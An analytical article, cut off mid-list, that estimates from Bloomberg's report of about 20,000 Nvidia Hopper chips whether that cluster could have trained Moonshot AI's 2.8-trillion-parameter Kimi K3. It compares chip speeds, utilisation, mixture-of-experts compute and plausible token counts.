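# What a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips implies about the training of Kimi K3

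## What Bloomberg reported and how to read it

Kimi K3 is a large language model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi chatbot and coding tools. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in early 2023, according to the research firm Sacra, and in February 2024 the Chinese internet group Alibaba led a $1 billion investment that valued the company at $2.5 billion. By October 2026 investors were reportedly valuing Moonshot at about $50 billion. Alibaba also rents out computing power through its cloud business and develops the Qwen models, which compete with Kimi.

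On 31 July 2026 Bloomberg News reported that Moonshot has access to about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips through Alibaba. Hopper is the generation of AI chips that Nvidia, an American company, released between 2022 and 2024. That is a lot of hardware, though not the newest, and good chips are scarce in China because US export controls restrict which chips American companies may sell to Chinese ones and on what terms. The report therefore raised a question that arithmetic can partly answer, which is whether 20,000 older chips could have produced a model like K3 or Moonshot had help from somewhere else.

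### How good Kimi K3 was

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are public, so that users can run it on their own machines, and adds that the training data and development process may stay private. K3 is open only in this sense, so anyone can download it but can't tell from the download how many chips were used to train it, or for how long.

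Moonshot AI conceded in its announcement, the *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, that K3 trailed two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was small in independent tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that puts competing models through the same tests, ranked K3 third, with 57 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, quotes the scores to one decimal place: 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.1 for K3.

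On GDPval-AA v2, a test of multi-step professional work, K3 had a rating of 1668 against Fable 5's 1760. These are Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which the difference between two ratings gives the odds of a win. On the usual scale, 92 points would mean that Fable 5's work beats K3's about 63 times in 100. On another benchmark of office work, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis measured only 31 points between them, which is not far from even odds. (The frontier has moved since July, and so has Moonshot: Artificial Analysis now points K3's users to a newer release, Kimi K3.1 Pro.)

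Moonshot, however, did not claim that K3 was cheap to train. Taboga recalls that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published its R1 model in January 2025 with a claim of very low training cost, and that Nvidia's shares fell 17% as the market reacted. Nvidia fell 4.6% around K3's release, during a chip selloff that Fortune (2026) reported was already under way. Outsiders had a model close to the American ones but no stated training cost, so a report about Moonshot's chips drew a lot of attention.

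### The report, claim by claim

Anhata Rooprai summarised Bloomberg's story for Reuters on the day it appeared. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. The cluster, a large group of chips that can work together on one job, accounts for "a key portion" of the computing power behind the Kimi models. Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud, so such an agreement would not be unusual.

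"A key portion" is vague, but it implies that Moonshot has other computing as well, so the company could have used more than 20,000 chips for K3. It could also have used fewer, because the phrase covers the whole Kimi family and presumably also the work of answering users. Moonshot ran so short of computing for that work after the release that, according to Taboga, it stopped taking new subscriptions for a while.

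Hopper includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20, which differ considerably in speed and memory. Several people close to Moonshot told Bloomberg that the agreement was for H200s, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*. This is sensitive because the H200 was once illegal in China and is now available there only in limited quantities.

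Alibaba responded in an emailed statement to Reuters: "The alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot from us is completely groundless." Taken literally, this denies only that Alibaba supplied H200s. The Next Web noted that Alibaba did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement and declined to name the chips involved. Asia Tech Review reported that Alibaba confirmed renting some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot.

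Several situations would fit both the agreement and the denial. The chips could be another Hopper model that Moonshot's people misidentified, or H200s that belong to someone else. The Next Web points out that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes used restricted chips that foreign firms own overseas and re-leased the capacity at home. If that happened here, the denial would depend on the words "from us". But that is a guess, and no published evidence favours it over the simpler reading.

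The one small piece of evidence from Moonshot itself is a test described in its K3 announcement, in which AI models had up to 24 hours to speed up low-level programs on Nvidia H200s and on another vendor's chips. So Moonshot apparently had access to at least some H200s by July. But such a test needs only a handful, and they could have come from any cloud provider.

The rest of Bloomberg's story concerns Blackwell processors, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. A person familiar with Moonshot's procurement said the company has a channel to them through Southeast Asia, but did not specify whether it rents them, which was generally legal at the time, or buys them, which would break US rules. Moonshot is also looking for more chips for its next model, which Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, describes as significantly larger than K3. Stan (2026),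 in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a later report, from November, on 32 servers with Blackwell chips. That report is based on documents that Moonshot says are inaccurate.

Nearly all of Bloomberg's report comes from unnamed people, and Reuters could not independently confirm it or reach Moonshot for comment. The agreement itself seems to be the most reliable part, since Alibaba had the chance to deny it and instead denied something narrower. Several sources support the H200 claim, but it has been flatly denied. The claim about the Blackwell channel seems to come from one person, although the US government separately makes a similar allegation.

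### From having a cluster to training K3 on it

Other outlets soon made stronger claims than Bloomberg had. The Next Web opened by stating that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, citing Bloomberg. Asia Tech Review did the same and also connected the cluster with Thailand, although Rooprai treats the Hopper chips and the Southeast Asian Blackwells as separate. Radio Seoul (2026) ran the headline "Moonshot AI Trained Kimi K3 on Alibaba-Provided Nvidia Chips", but its article says more loosely that those chips provided much of the computing behind the Kimi series.

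Rooprai's summary does not link the cluster to K3's training in particular. That link is an inference, though it may well be right. InfoQ (2025) reported that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on H800s, which are also Hopper chips, and a company would probably train its biggest model on its biggest cluster. None of these accounts gives the share of the chips used for K3 or the dates when Moonshot had them, and The Next Web calls their physical location unclear.

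These gaps greatly affect any estimate of the GPU-hours used to train K3. A GPU-hour is one GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip Nvidia makes) running for one hour. If all 20,000 chips worked on K3 for 100 days, they would total 48 million GPU-hours. If half of them worked on it for 50 days, they would total 12 million, a quarter as many. Both cases are hypothetical, and both fit Bloomberg's report equally well. The chips' location doesn't change the total, but it matters legally because US rules have treated chips inside China differently from chips that a Chinese company rents abroad.

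### Why 2.8 trillion parameters do not settle the matter

Besides the GPU-hours, one would need to know how much computing K3 required, and its headline size is a poor guide to that.

Training a model like K3 starts with pre-training. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and training adjusts its parameters slightly whenever it predicts badly. This happens in a single long run, called the main training run, which produces the base model. A shorter stage of fine-tuning on example answers follows, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it based on how well it does.

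According to a set of third-party notes also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to make several versions of K3 specialised for different subjects and levels of effort, then trained a single model on their outputs, a technique called distillation. In this step Moonshot distilled its own models, so it is separate from the accusation that Moonshot distilled American ones.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, and a chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second. Nvidia states a peak speed for each chip, but no training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A run's utilisation is the share of the peak speed that it turns into useful arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a chip takes 100 hours to do what it could do in 40 at its peak speed.

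The number of FLOP needed to process a token depends mainly on how many parameters the token passes through. K3 is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its parameters sit in sub-networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 896 experts, and a small routing component picks 16 of them for each token. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists two more experts that every token uses. Including these and the other shared parts, a token passes through 104 billion parameters, a figure that the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), also gives. These activated parameters are about 3.7% of the total.

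A model with more total parameters can activate fewer of them per token. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters and activates 32 billion, according to its own report, *Kimi K2* (2025), while DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion and activates 37 billion. K2 is about 1.5 times as large as R1 but needs somewhat less arithmetic for each token. genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, compares K3 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion. K3 is about 1.7 times as large in total but activates more than twice as many parameters per token, so anyone comparing the two by total parameters would underestimate the compute needed to train K3.

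Training compute also depends on the amount of text. Training the same model on twice as many tokens takes twice as much computation. Moonshot reported that it pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The abstract of the K3 report gives no such figure, and Moonshot has reportedly disclosed neither K3's token count nor the chips it used. K3 has 104 billion activated parameters to K2's 32 billion, so it needs roughly 3.25 times as much arithmetic per token, but outsiders have to estimate the number of tokens.

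All 2.8 trillion parameters count toward the memory K3 needs, because every expert has to be stored even while it is idle. The published K3 keeps most of its weights at four bits, or half a byte, each. That comes to about 1.4 terabytes, roughly what ten H200s can hold. Training takes several times more memory. The total size therefore sets a minimum number of chips that must work together, but it is little help in estimating how long they have to run.

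### Three explanations

If 20,000 Hopper chips turn out to be too few for K3, or only just enough, better methods could make up the difference. Moonshot AI claims that changes to K3's design, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability.

Moonshot may also have used newer chips. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged on 22 July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com covered this in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a headline that presents the allegation as fact. Ferreira (2026) covered the same allegation a week later in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

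The remaining explanation is distillation from American models. Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, though, as The Next Web noted, he gave no evidence. Moonshot could have used better methods, some Blackwells and Fable's outputs together, in which case the question is how much each contributed.

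## How much training 20,000 Hopper chips can deliver

The amount of training a cluster can deliver is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Labs do the same calculation when they plan a model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of A.X K2 (a Korean model, not to be confused with Kimi K2) started from 512 Nvidia B200 chips and about 70 days, estimated how many FLOP that would give them, and then looked for the best design within that budget. An outsider has less information about Moonshot. Bloomberg's sources give the number of chips, but the peak speed depends on which Hopper chip it is. The utilisation has to be estimated from other companies' runs, and the training time, here 90 days, is an assumption.

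### The four Hopper chips

The table compares the Hopper chips that could be in the cluster. It lists their "dense" speeds for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. Nvidia often quotes speeds twice as high for calculations in which half of the numbers are zeros, but large training runs don't normally benefit from that.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory (GB) | Link speed within a server (GB per second, both directions) |
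|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 400 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 900 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 900 |

The H100's speed comes from an Nvidia benchmarking guide, and its memory and link speed come from the hardware notes in *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). The other rows use the commonly published specifications.

Nvidia made the H800 and the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with successive US rules. The H800 is an H100 with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. The H20 has the H100's fast links and some extra memory, but Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed by 85%.

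The link speeds in the table apply only inside one server, which usually holds eight chips. Connections between servers are much slower. On the H100 cluster in *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts*, a chip can send 450 GB per second to the other chips in its server but only 50 GB per second to the rest of the cluster.

H200s would probably do a little better in practice than H100s because they have more memory, although the formula treats them as equal. When Moonshot trained K2, it stored each parameter in two bytes and a running total of the adjustments to it in another four. According to *Kimi K2*, this came to about 6 terabytes, which Moonshot spread over each group of 256 chips. Memory was already tight, and Moonshot had to keep moving intermediate results to the servers' ordinary memory and back. The same scheme would take about 17 terabytes for K3, enough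 to fill 210 H100s or 119 H200s before the chips had stored anything else.

### Utilisation in two earlier runs

Nobody outside Moonshot knows what utilisation it achieved on K3, but DeepSeek and Meta have published enough to calculate the utilisation of two earlier training runs on Hopper chips.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 37 billion activated parameters. Training takes about six FLOP per activated parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so the main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this run used 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. Dividing the main run's FLOP by its chip time gives about 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 35% of the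 H800's 16-bit peak.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has no separate experts, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s with a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta counted 30.84 million GPU-hours, which works out to 342 trillion FLOP per second per chip, again 35% of the chip's peak.

The close agreement is partly luck. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which an H800's peak is twice as high, and DeepSeek's utilisation was only about 17% of that peak. The rule of six FLOP also leaves out some work, mainly comparisons between the tokens of a text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counts 250 billion FLOP per token for V3, while the rule gives 222 billion. Using that count raises the speed to 386 trillion FLOP per second, or 39% of the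 16-bit peak.

The total could also be wrong in the other direction. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly 2.664 million. The total therefore looks like a measured rate multiplied by the number of tokens, rather than a log of every hour the chips were reserved. If so, it may leave out time lost to breakdowns.

Meta reports a utilisation of 38% to 43% for Llama while the run was working, depending on the stage of training. The 35% comes from dividing by all the GPU-hours, which presumably include some time when the chips were waiting for repairs or restarts, and perhaps some later training. The lower figure is more useful for Moonshot's cluster, since the aim is to convert calendar days to FLOP.

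Other runs have done much better or much worse. ByteDance reached 55.2% utilisation when training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), but those chips were from the generation before Hopper, and slower chips are easier to keep supplied with data. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions a run that took about 57 days when its measured utilisation implied about 25. So 35% is a reasonable middle value for a competent team on Hopper chips, with 20% as a poor result and 45% as a very good one.

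### The sum for 90 days

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so 20,000 of them could do about 2.0 × 10^19. At 35% utilisation, the cluster would deliver 6.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 6 × 10^23 a day and 5.4 × 10^25 in 90 days. H800s and H200s have the same peak speed, so they would give the same result. With H20s, the cluster would deliver only about 9 × 10^22 FLOP a day.

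| Utilisation | 20,000 H100s, H800s or H200s for 90 days | 20,000 H20s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 45% | 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

At 35% utilization, 20,000 of the faster chips could repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run in about 64 days and DeepSeek-V3's in five and a half days. With H20s, the Llama run would take about 14 months and the V3 run about 37 days.

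Ninety days is fairly long for a training run, but not excessive. DeepSeek finished V3's main run in less than two months, and Meta's GPU-hours would amount to 78 days with all 16,384 chips running continuously. The total is proportional to the time, so assuming 45 days instead would halve every figure in the table.

Using 8-bit arithmetic could raise these totals, because Hopper chips do it twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia gives the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. If Moonshot had trained K3 this way and gotten the full speedup, 90 days on the faster chips would have delivered about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

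That is a ceiling, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that real runs stay well below it. Because 8-bit numbers are very coarse, DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of V3, such as attention and the routing of tokens to experts, in 16 or 32 bits. It also found that H800s lose precision when they add up the products of 8-bit numbers, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it regularly moved the partial sums to another part of the chip, which adds them more exactly. With these precautions, the prediction error of two smaller test models stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training. But V3 reached only about the same useful speed per chip as Llama, which Meta trained in 16-bit. Presumably the H800's slower links and the extra traffic of a mixture of experts used up much of the gain.

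Moonshot was more cautious with K2. It used 8-bit numbers to store some intermediate results but not to calculate, because preliminary tests had shown a risk of worse performance. The four-bit weights of the published K3 are only weak evidence that Moonshot has since changed its mind. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Moonshot trained K3 for the four-bit format only from the fine-tuning stage onward, after the main training run. The 16-bit totals therefore seem safer to use for the main run.

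### Which Hopper chip it could be

Most of the public argument has been about whether the chips are H200s. If they are H100s or H800s instead, the total computing power is about the same, but if they are H20s, it is almost seven times smaller. Alibaba's denial covers only H200s, so it is consistent with either alternative.

There are some reasons to think the chips could be H20s. The H20 may well have been the Hopper chip that Alibaba could get most easily. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that roughly a million H20s were already in China, and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million, though the US government intervened soon afterwards. IFP also rates the H20 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, the work of running a finished model to answer users. An investor with many H20s could easily agree on a deal with a start-up that has a popular chatbot, and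 such a cluster could still provide "a key portion" of the computing behind the Kimi models. Someone may even have confused the H20 with the H200, though that is only a guess.

Large models can be trained on H20s, and IFP thinks that Tencent probably trained Hunyuan-Large on them. An H20 may also achieve higher utilisation than the 35% assumed for an H100. It has the same fast links but does much less arithmetic on the data that arrives, so it should spend less of its time waiting. But better utilisation can't make up the difference. Even if 20,000 H20s ran at full peak speed for 90 days, which no cluster does, they would deliver 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The same number of the faster chips would deliver more than that at 20% utilisation.

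The evidence for one of the faster chips is somewhat better. Even if Bloomberg's sources were wrong about the H200, they may have been right about the class of chip. Moonshot also has a history with the H800, on which it trained K2. Its software for that run could use any number of servers that was a multiple of 32. At eight chips per server, 78 such blocks make 19,968 chips, so Moonshot at least had a method that could in principle grow to a cluster of this size. (The same method would work with other Hopper chips in similar servers, so this doesn't identify the model.)

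The H800 would fit both K2's history and Alibaba's denial, but no one quoted so far has named it for this cluster. The cluster might also mix chips. Half H800s and half H20s would deliver about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, assuming Moonshot could divide the work so that the faster chips didn't have to wait for the slower ones. The faster chips seem more likely than the H20, so the calculations below use them as the main case. But the H20 remains a real possibility, and it would change the answer more than any reasonable disagreement about utilisation.

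### Breakdowns

Thousands of chips training one model work in lockstep, so one failed chip can stop all of them. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama's training. Of these, 47 were planned, and Meta traced about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. On average, the run stopped about every 2.8 hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 20,000 would stop about every 2.25 hours.

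The failure rate of a cluster doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to its number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) gives a mean time between failures of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for Llama's job on 16,000. The larger job had about sixteen times as many chips but failed about three times as often. The comparison is rough because the jobs were different.

How quickly a team gets the run going again matters more. Developers save the state of the model at intervals, so that a failure loses only the work since the last save. Meta automated most of its recovery, needed significant manual intervention only three times in those 54 days, and kept the run doing useful work more than 90% of the time. ByteDance managed 97% on 9,600 chips over three months, the length of run assumed here, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. A good team can therefore keep these losses to a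 few per cent, but a less prepared one may lose half of its time, as happened in the run that took 57 days instead of 25.

Chips that run slowly without failing also reduce a cluster's output. Meta found that a single slow chip could hold back thousands of others, and that midday heat changed the speed of the run by 1% to 2%. The 35% already reflects these losses, at least in Meta's case, so subtracting them separately would count them twice.

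### Traffic between chips

A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but adds communication between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results sent back. On DeepSeek's H800s, this communication took roughly as long as the arithmetic. If DeepSeek had done one after the other, its chips would have spent about half their time waiting.

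DeepSeek avoided most of the waiting by splitting the work into chunks, so that a chip could calculate on one chunk while the data for another was in transit. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because the links between servers were about a third as fast as those inside them. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's small processing units for moving data, which left fewer for calculation. An H100 has 132 such units, and if the closely related H800 has the same number, DeepSeek set aside about 15% of them.

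K3 could be harder to train efficiently than V3 or K2. It sends each token to 16 routed experts, while V3 and K2 use eight, which would tend to increase the traffic between chips. Delays also occur when too many tokens go to the same expert, because the chip that holds it falls behind and the others have to wait. Moonshot says in *Kimi K3* that the model's training was "perfectly balanced" in this respect. If that is accurate, it removes one important source of delay, but it is little help in estimating how much time K3's chips spent waiting for data.

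Training on long texts can also lower utilisation. Llama's fell from 41% to 38% when Meta increased the length of passages from about 8,000 tokens to about 131,000. K3 accepts up to a million tokens. Moonshot has changed how the model handles long texts, so its utilisation may not fall in the same way, but Llama's decline is another reason not to assume 45%.

### One cluster or several

The calculation so far assumes that all 20,000 chips sit close together and work on one job. Distance matters even inside a single building. Meta's cluster had 24,000 chips in groups of 3,072. Chips within a group could all communicate at full speed, but the network between groups had only a seventh of the capacity needed for that, so Meta had to arrange Llama's training to send as little data as possible between them. The constraint is usually much tighter between data centres in different cities. A company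 can still train one model across several sites, for instance by having each site train its own copy and combining the results from time to time, but this is difficult, and it is often easier to give each site a separate job.

If the chips are H20s in China, there may also have been a legal reason to spread them out. IFP calculated that under the US rules of early 2025, a data centre in China with more than about 2,700 H20s counted as a supercomputer, and H20s were not allowed in supercomputers. Keeping 20,000 chips within that limit would take eight data centres. IFP doubted that Chinese companies respected the limit, because a single large site has such great advantages.

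There is little direct evidence of how Moonshot's computing is arranged. According to the disputed documents that Stan described in November, Moonshot rented 32 servers in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, under a deal signed in August. That was after K3's release, so those servers can't have contributed to its training, and Moonshot denies any business relationship with their owner. At most, the documents are weak evidence that the company adds capacity in small amounts wherever it can find it. It is unclear whether the cluster from Alibaba grew in the same way.

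If K3's main training run had shared the chips with other jobs, using half of them for 60 days instead of all of them for 90, it would have received 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original figure.

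## How much computing the main training run of Kimi K3 needed

Even that third might have been enough for K3. The rule of six FLOP that gave DeepSeek-V3's total applies to K3 as well:

training FLOP = 6 × activated parameters × training tokens

For K3 only the number of tokens is unknown, and the plausible guesses differ by a factor of about three.

### Where the 6 comes from

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these numbers by its parameters and adds up the products to get a new list for the next layer. A parameter therefore takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOP.

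After the model predicts the next token, training works backwards from the error, layer by layer. Each layer needs two more calculations, both about as large as the first. One finds how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, which training uses to adjust them. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the layer before it needs for its own two calculations. Each calculation takes two FLOP per parameter, which brings the total to six FLOP per parameter for each token. Adjusting the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but training does that only once per batch, usually of millions of tokens, so it adds very little to the total.

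K3 activates 104.2 billion parameters per token, so the rule gives about 6.25 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The parameter count is well supported, since Tim Rots counted 104.1 billion in a reimplementation of K3 based on the technical report.

The 104 billion parameters that K3 uses for each token are about twice what a quick calculation would suggest. Each token uses one in 56 of the routed experts, and dividing K3's 2.78 trillion parameters by 56 gives about 50 billion. That is about right for the routed experts alone. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, adapted its software to train K3 further. From their figures, about 49 billion of the 104 billion parameters are in the routed experts. The other 55 billion are in parts that every token passes through, such as attention and the two shared experts.

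### What the rule leaves out

Attention is the part of a model that relates tokens to each other. In ordinary, or full, attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones to determine which are relevant, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. The rule doesn't count these comparisons because they involve no parameters.

K3 avoids most of this work. Only 24 of its 93 layers use full attention, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which takes the layout from K3's released configuration. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a summary of the tokens so far and updates it with each new one. In codepointer's description, the summary consists of tables of 128 by 128 numbers. It never gets bigger, so the hundred-thousandth token takes these layers no more work than the hundredth.

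The amount of arithmetic in the 24 full layers depends on how long the training texts were. Rots lists four stages, with windows of about 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and finally a million tokens. If each full layer has 64 sets of comparisons (called heads) and each head works with 128 numbers per token, roughly as in K2, the comparisons would add about 1.5% to the rule's figure with texts of 8,000 tokens, 12% at 64,000 and 50% at 256,000. At a million tokens they would add about 200%, tripling the arithmetic per token. If all 93 layers used full attention, the comparisons at that length would take more than seven times as much arithmetic as the parameters.

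Developers usually do most of their pre-training on short passages and leave the long ones for the end. In a hypothetical split where 90% of K3's tokens came in the first stage, 6% in the second, 3% in the third and 1% in the last, the average addition would be about 6%. The actual addition could well be lower for the same split, because Moonshot kept documents separate. When several short documents fill one long window, the model doesn't compare tokens from one with tokens from another, so only long documents require the full additional computing.

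K3 also has "attention residuals", connections that let a layer draw directly on the results of much earlier layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* cites Moonshot's figure of about 4% for the training overhead they add. Together with the attention comparisons, they might put the true total 10% above the rule's estimate. For DeepSeek-V3, the fuller count of arithmetic was about 13% above the rule's estimate.

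The estimate also leaves out recomputation, in which the chips repeat calculations to save memory. The backward pass of training reuses each layer's intermediate results, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so a developer can discard some and calculate them again. Moonshot wrote a program for K3 that handles these results case by case, according to an analysis of *Kimi K3* by Tencent Technology. The program can keep a result on the chip, move it to the server's ordinary memory, compress it to 8 bits, or discard it and recalculate it later. If Moonshot had discarded everything, the chips would have done the forward calculation twice, and the factor of 6 in the estimate would become 8.

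None of this requires more than a small correction, if any, to the number of days. The 35% utilisation already accounts for any attention work and recomputation in DeepSeek's and Meta's runs, because that work took chip time without adding to the FLOP the rule counts. K3's run would be longer than the estimates below only if it involved extra work beyond what DeepSeek and Meta did.

### What Moonshot disclosed about the run

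According to Tencent Technology, Moonshot did not disclose the GPU-hours, the chips or the token count, although it published many other details. Its 47-page technical report describes the model's layers, the software that spread it over many chips and the reinforcement learning. Moonshot also published some of the code.

It also described the training schedule, but without revealing the run's length. The learning rate, which controls how much each step adjusts the parameters, rises during the first 1% of training and then falls along a cosine curve. Moonshot had to choose the total length in advance to use this schedule, but the same curve fits a run of 15 trillion tokens or one of 50 trillion. The claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 doesn't reveal the length either, since it is a ratio between two ways of training and could hold for a run of any size.

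Moonshot had become less open about the size of its training data before K3. It gave K2's token count in the first lines of the K2 report, but Nvidia's model card for K2.6, the last version before K3, lists the size of the training data as "Undisclosed".

### Three token counts

The lowest plausible number of training tokens for K3 is probably 15.5 trillion, the number Moonshot used for K2. Some other developers were still using about that many in 2026. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report of a Korean model, gives about 12.5 trillion, but Motif's tokens are unusually long. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers that Motif's developers compared. The Korean model A.X K2 activates 33 billion parameters, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*. If its 512 B200s ran at 35% of their usual published peak for the planned 70 days, they would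 have processed about 12 trillion tokens.

A middle figure of 30 trillion tokens is based on Moonshot's K2.5, which was trained on text and images together (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). According to Nvidia's model card, Moonshot made K2.5 by training the K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. Including K2's training, that brought the total to about 30 trillion by early 2026. Moonshot couldn't turn K2.5 into K3 just by training it further, because K3 has 93 layers instead of 61 and more than twice as many experts per layer. But it could reuse the data, and K3 also handles images.

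If Moonshot kept K2's ratio of about 484 training tokens per activated parameter, K3 would need about 50 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400 would give about 42 trillion. Both ratios are far above 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for reaching a given quality with the least training compute, which would give K3 only about 2 trillion tokens. Developers exceed it because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run for users. The ratio doesn't have to stay the same as models grow, though, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on fewer than 40 tokens per parameter.

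| Training tokens | Training FLOP | Days on 20,000 H100s, H800s or H200s | Days on 20,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 16 | 108 |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 31 | 210 |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 | 52 | 349 |

The estimates in days assume that the whole cluster works on K3 at 35% utilisation. With the faster chips, the three runs would take about 8, 15 and 25 million GPU-hours.

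Thirty trillion tokens seems the best single guess. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot argues in the introduction to its report that open-model developers have neglected the computing used before a model's release, meaning bigger models and more data. It would be odd to make that argument and then train K3 on the same amount of text as K2, or half as much as K2.5. But good text is limited, and so were Moonshot's chips. With a fixed amount of computing, a company that activates more parameters has to train on fewer tokens, and Moonshot more than tripled the active parameters.

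With the faster Hopper chips, K3 would be feasible under any of the three figures. All three runs fit easily within 90 days, in which the cluster could process about 86 trillion tokens. Even at a poor 20% utilisation, they would take 28, 55 and 91 days. Half of the chips could process about 29 trillion tokens in 60 days, nearly the middle figure.

Training K3 would have been much harder on H20s. In 90 days, 20,000 H20s could process only about 13 trillion tokens, fewer than K2 was trained on. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, so a run of 349 days would have had to start almost immediately after K2's release and would have left about two weeks for everything after pre-training, which in practice rules it out. A run of 210 days would have left five months for designing K3 beforehand and for all the later training, which is possible but tight. If the chips were H20s, either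 K3 was trained on relatively few tokens or Moonshot trained it partly on other chips.

The spare time on faster chips would have gone to other work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, found that final training runs used less than half of the research computing at two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Moonshot also seems to have needed only one such run so far. K3.1 Pro, released in October, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot didn't repeat the pre-training, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026; roughly, "Kimi wants everything but has limited chips"). Moonshot did replace the attention in the 24 full layers, as Raschka notes, which presumably took some further training.

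### Whether K3 would fit in memory

Storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes far fewer than 20,000 chips. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights take up 5.56 terabytes. Tencent Technology points out that about 70 chips with 80 GB each could store that.

The 17 terabytes estimated earlier for training cover only the weights and the running total of adjustments. The optimiser, the procedure that uses that total to change the weights, also needs memory. It normally keeps a more precise copy of every parameter, because many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number, and an average of past adjustments, so that a single unusual batch doesn't change the model too much.

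Feng and Bertoncini had to store all this when they trained K3 at Applied Compute. Their software keeps these items for each parameter:

- the working weight, in two bytes
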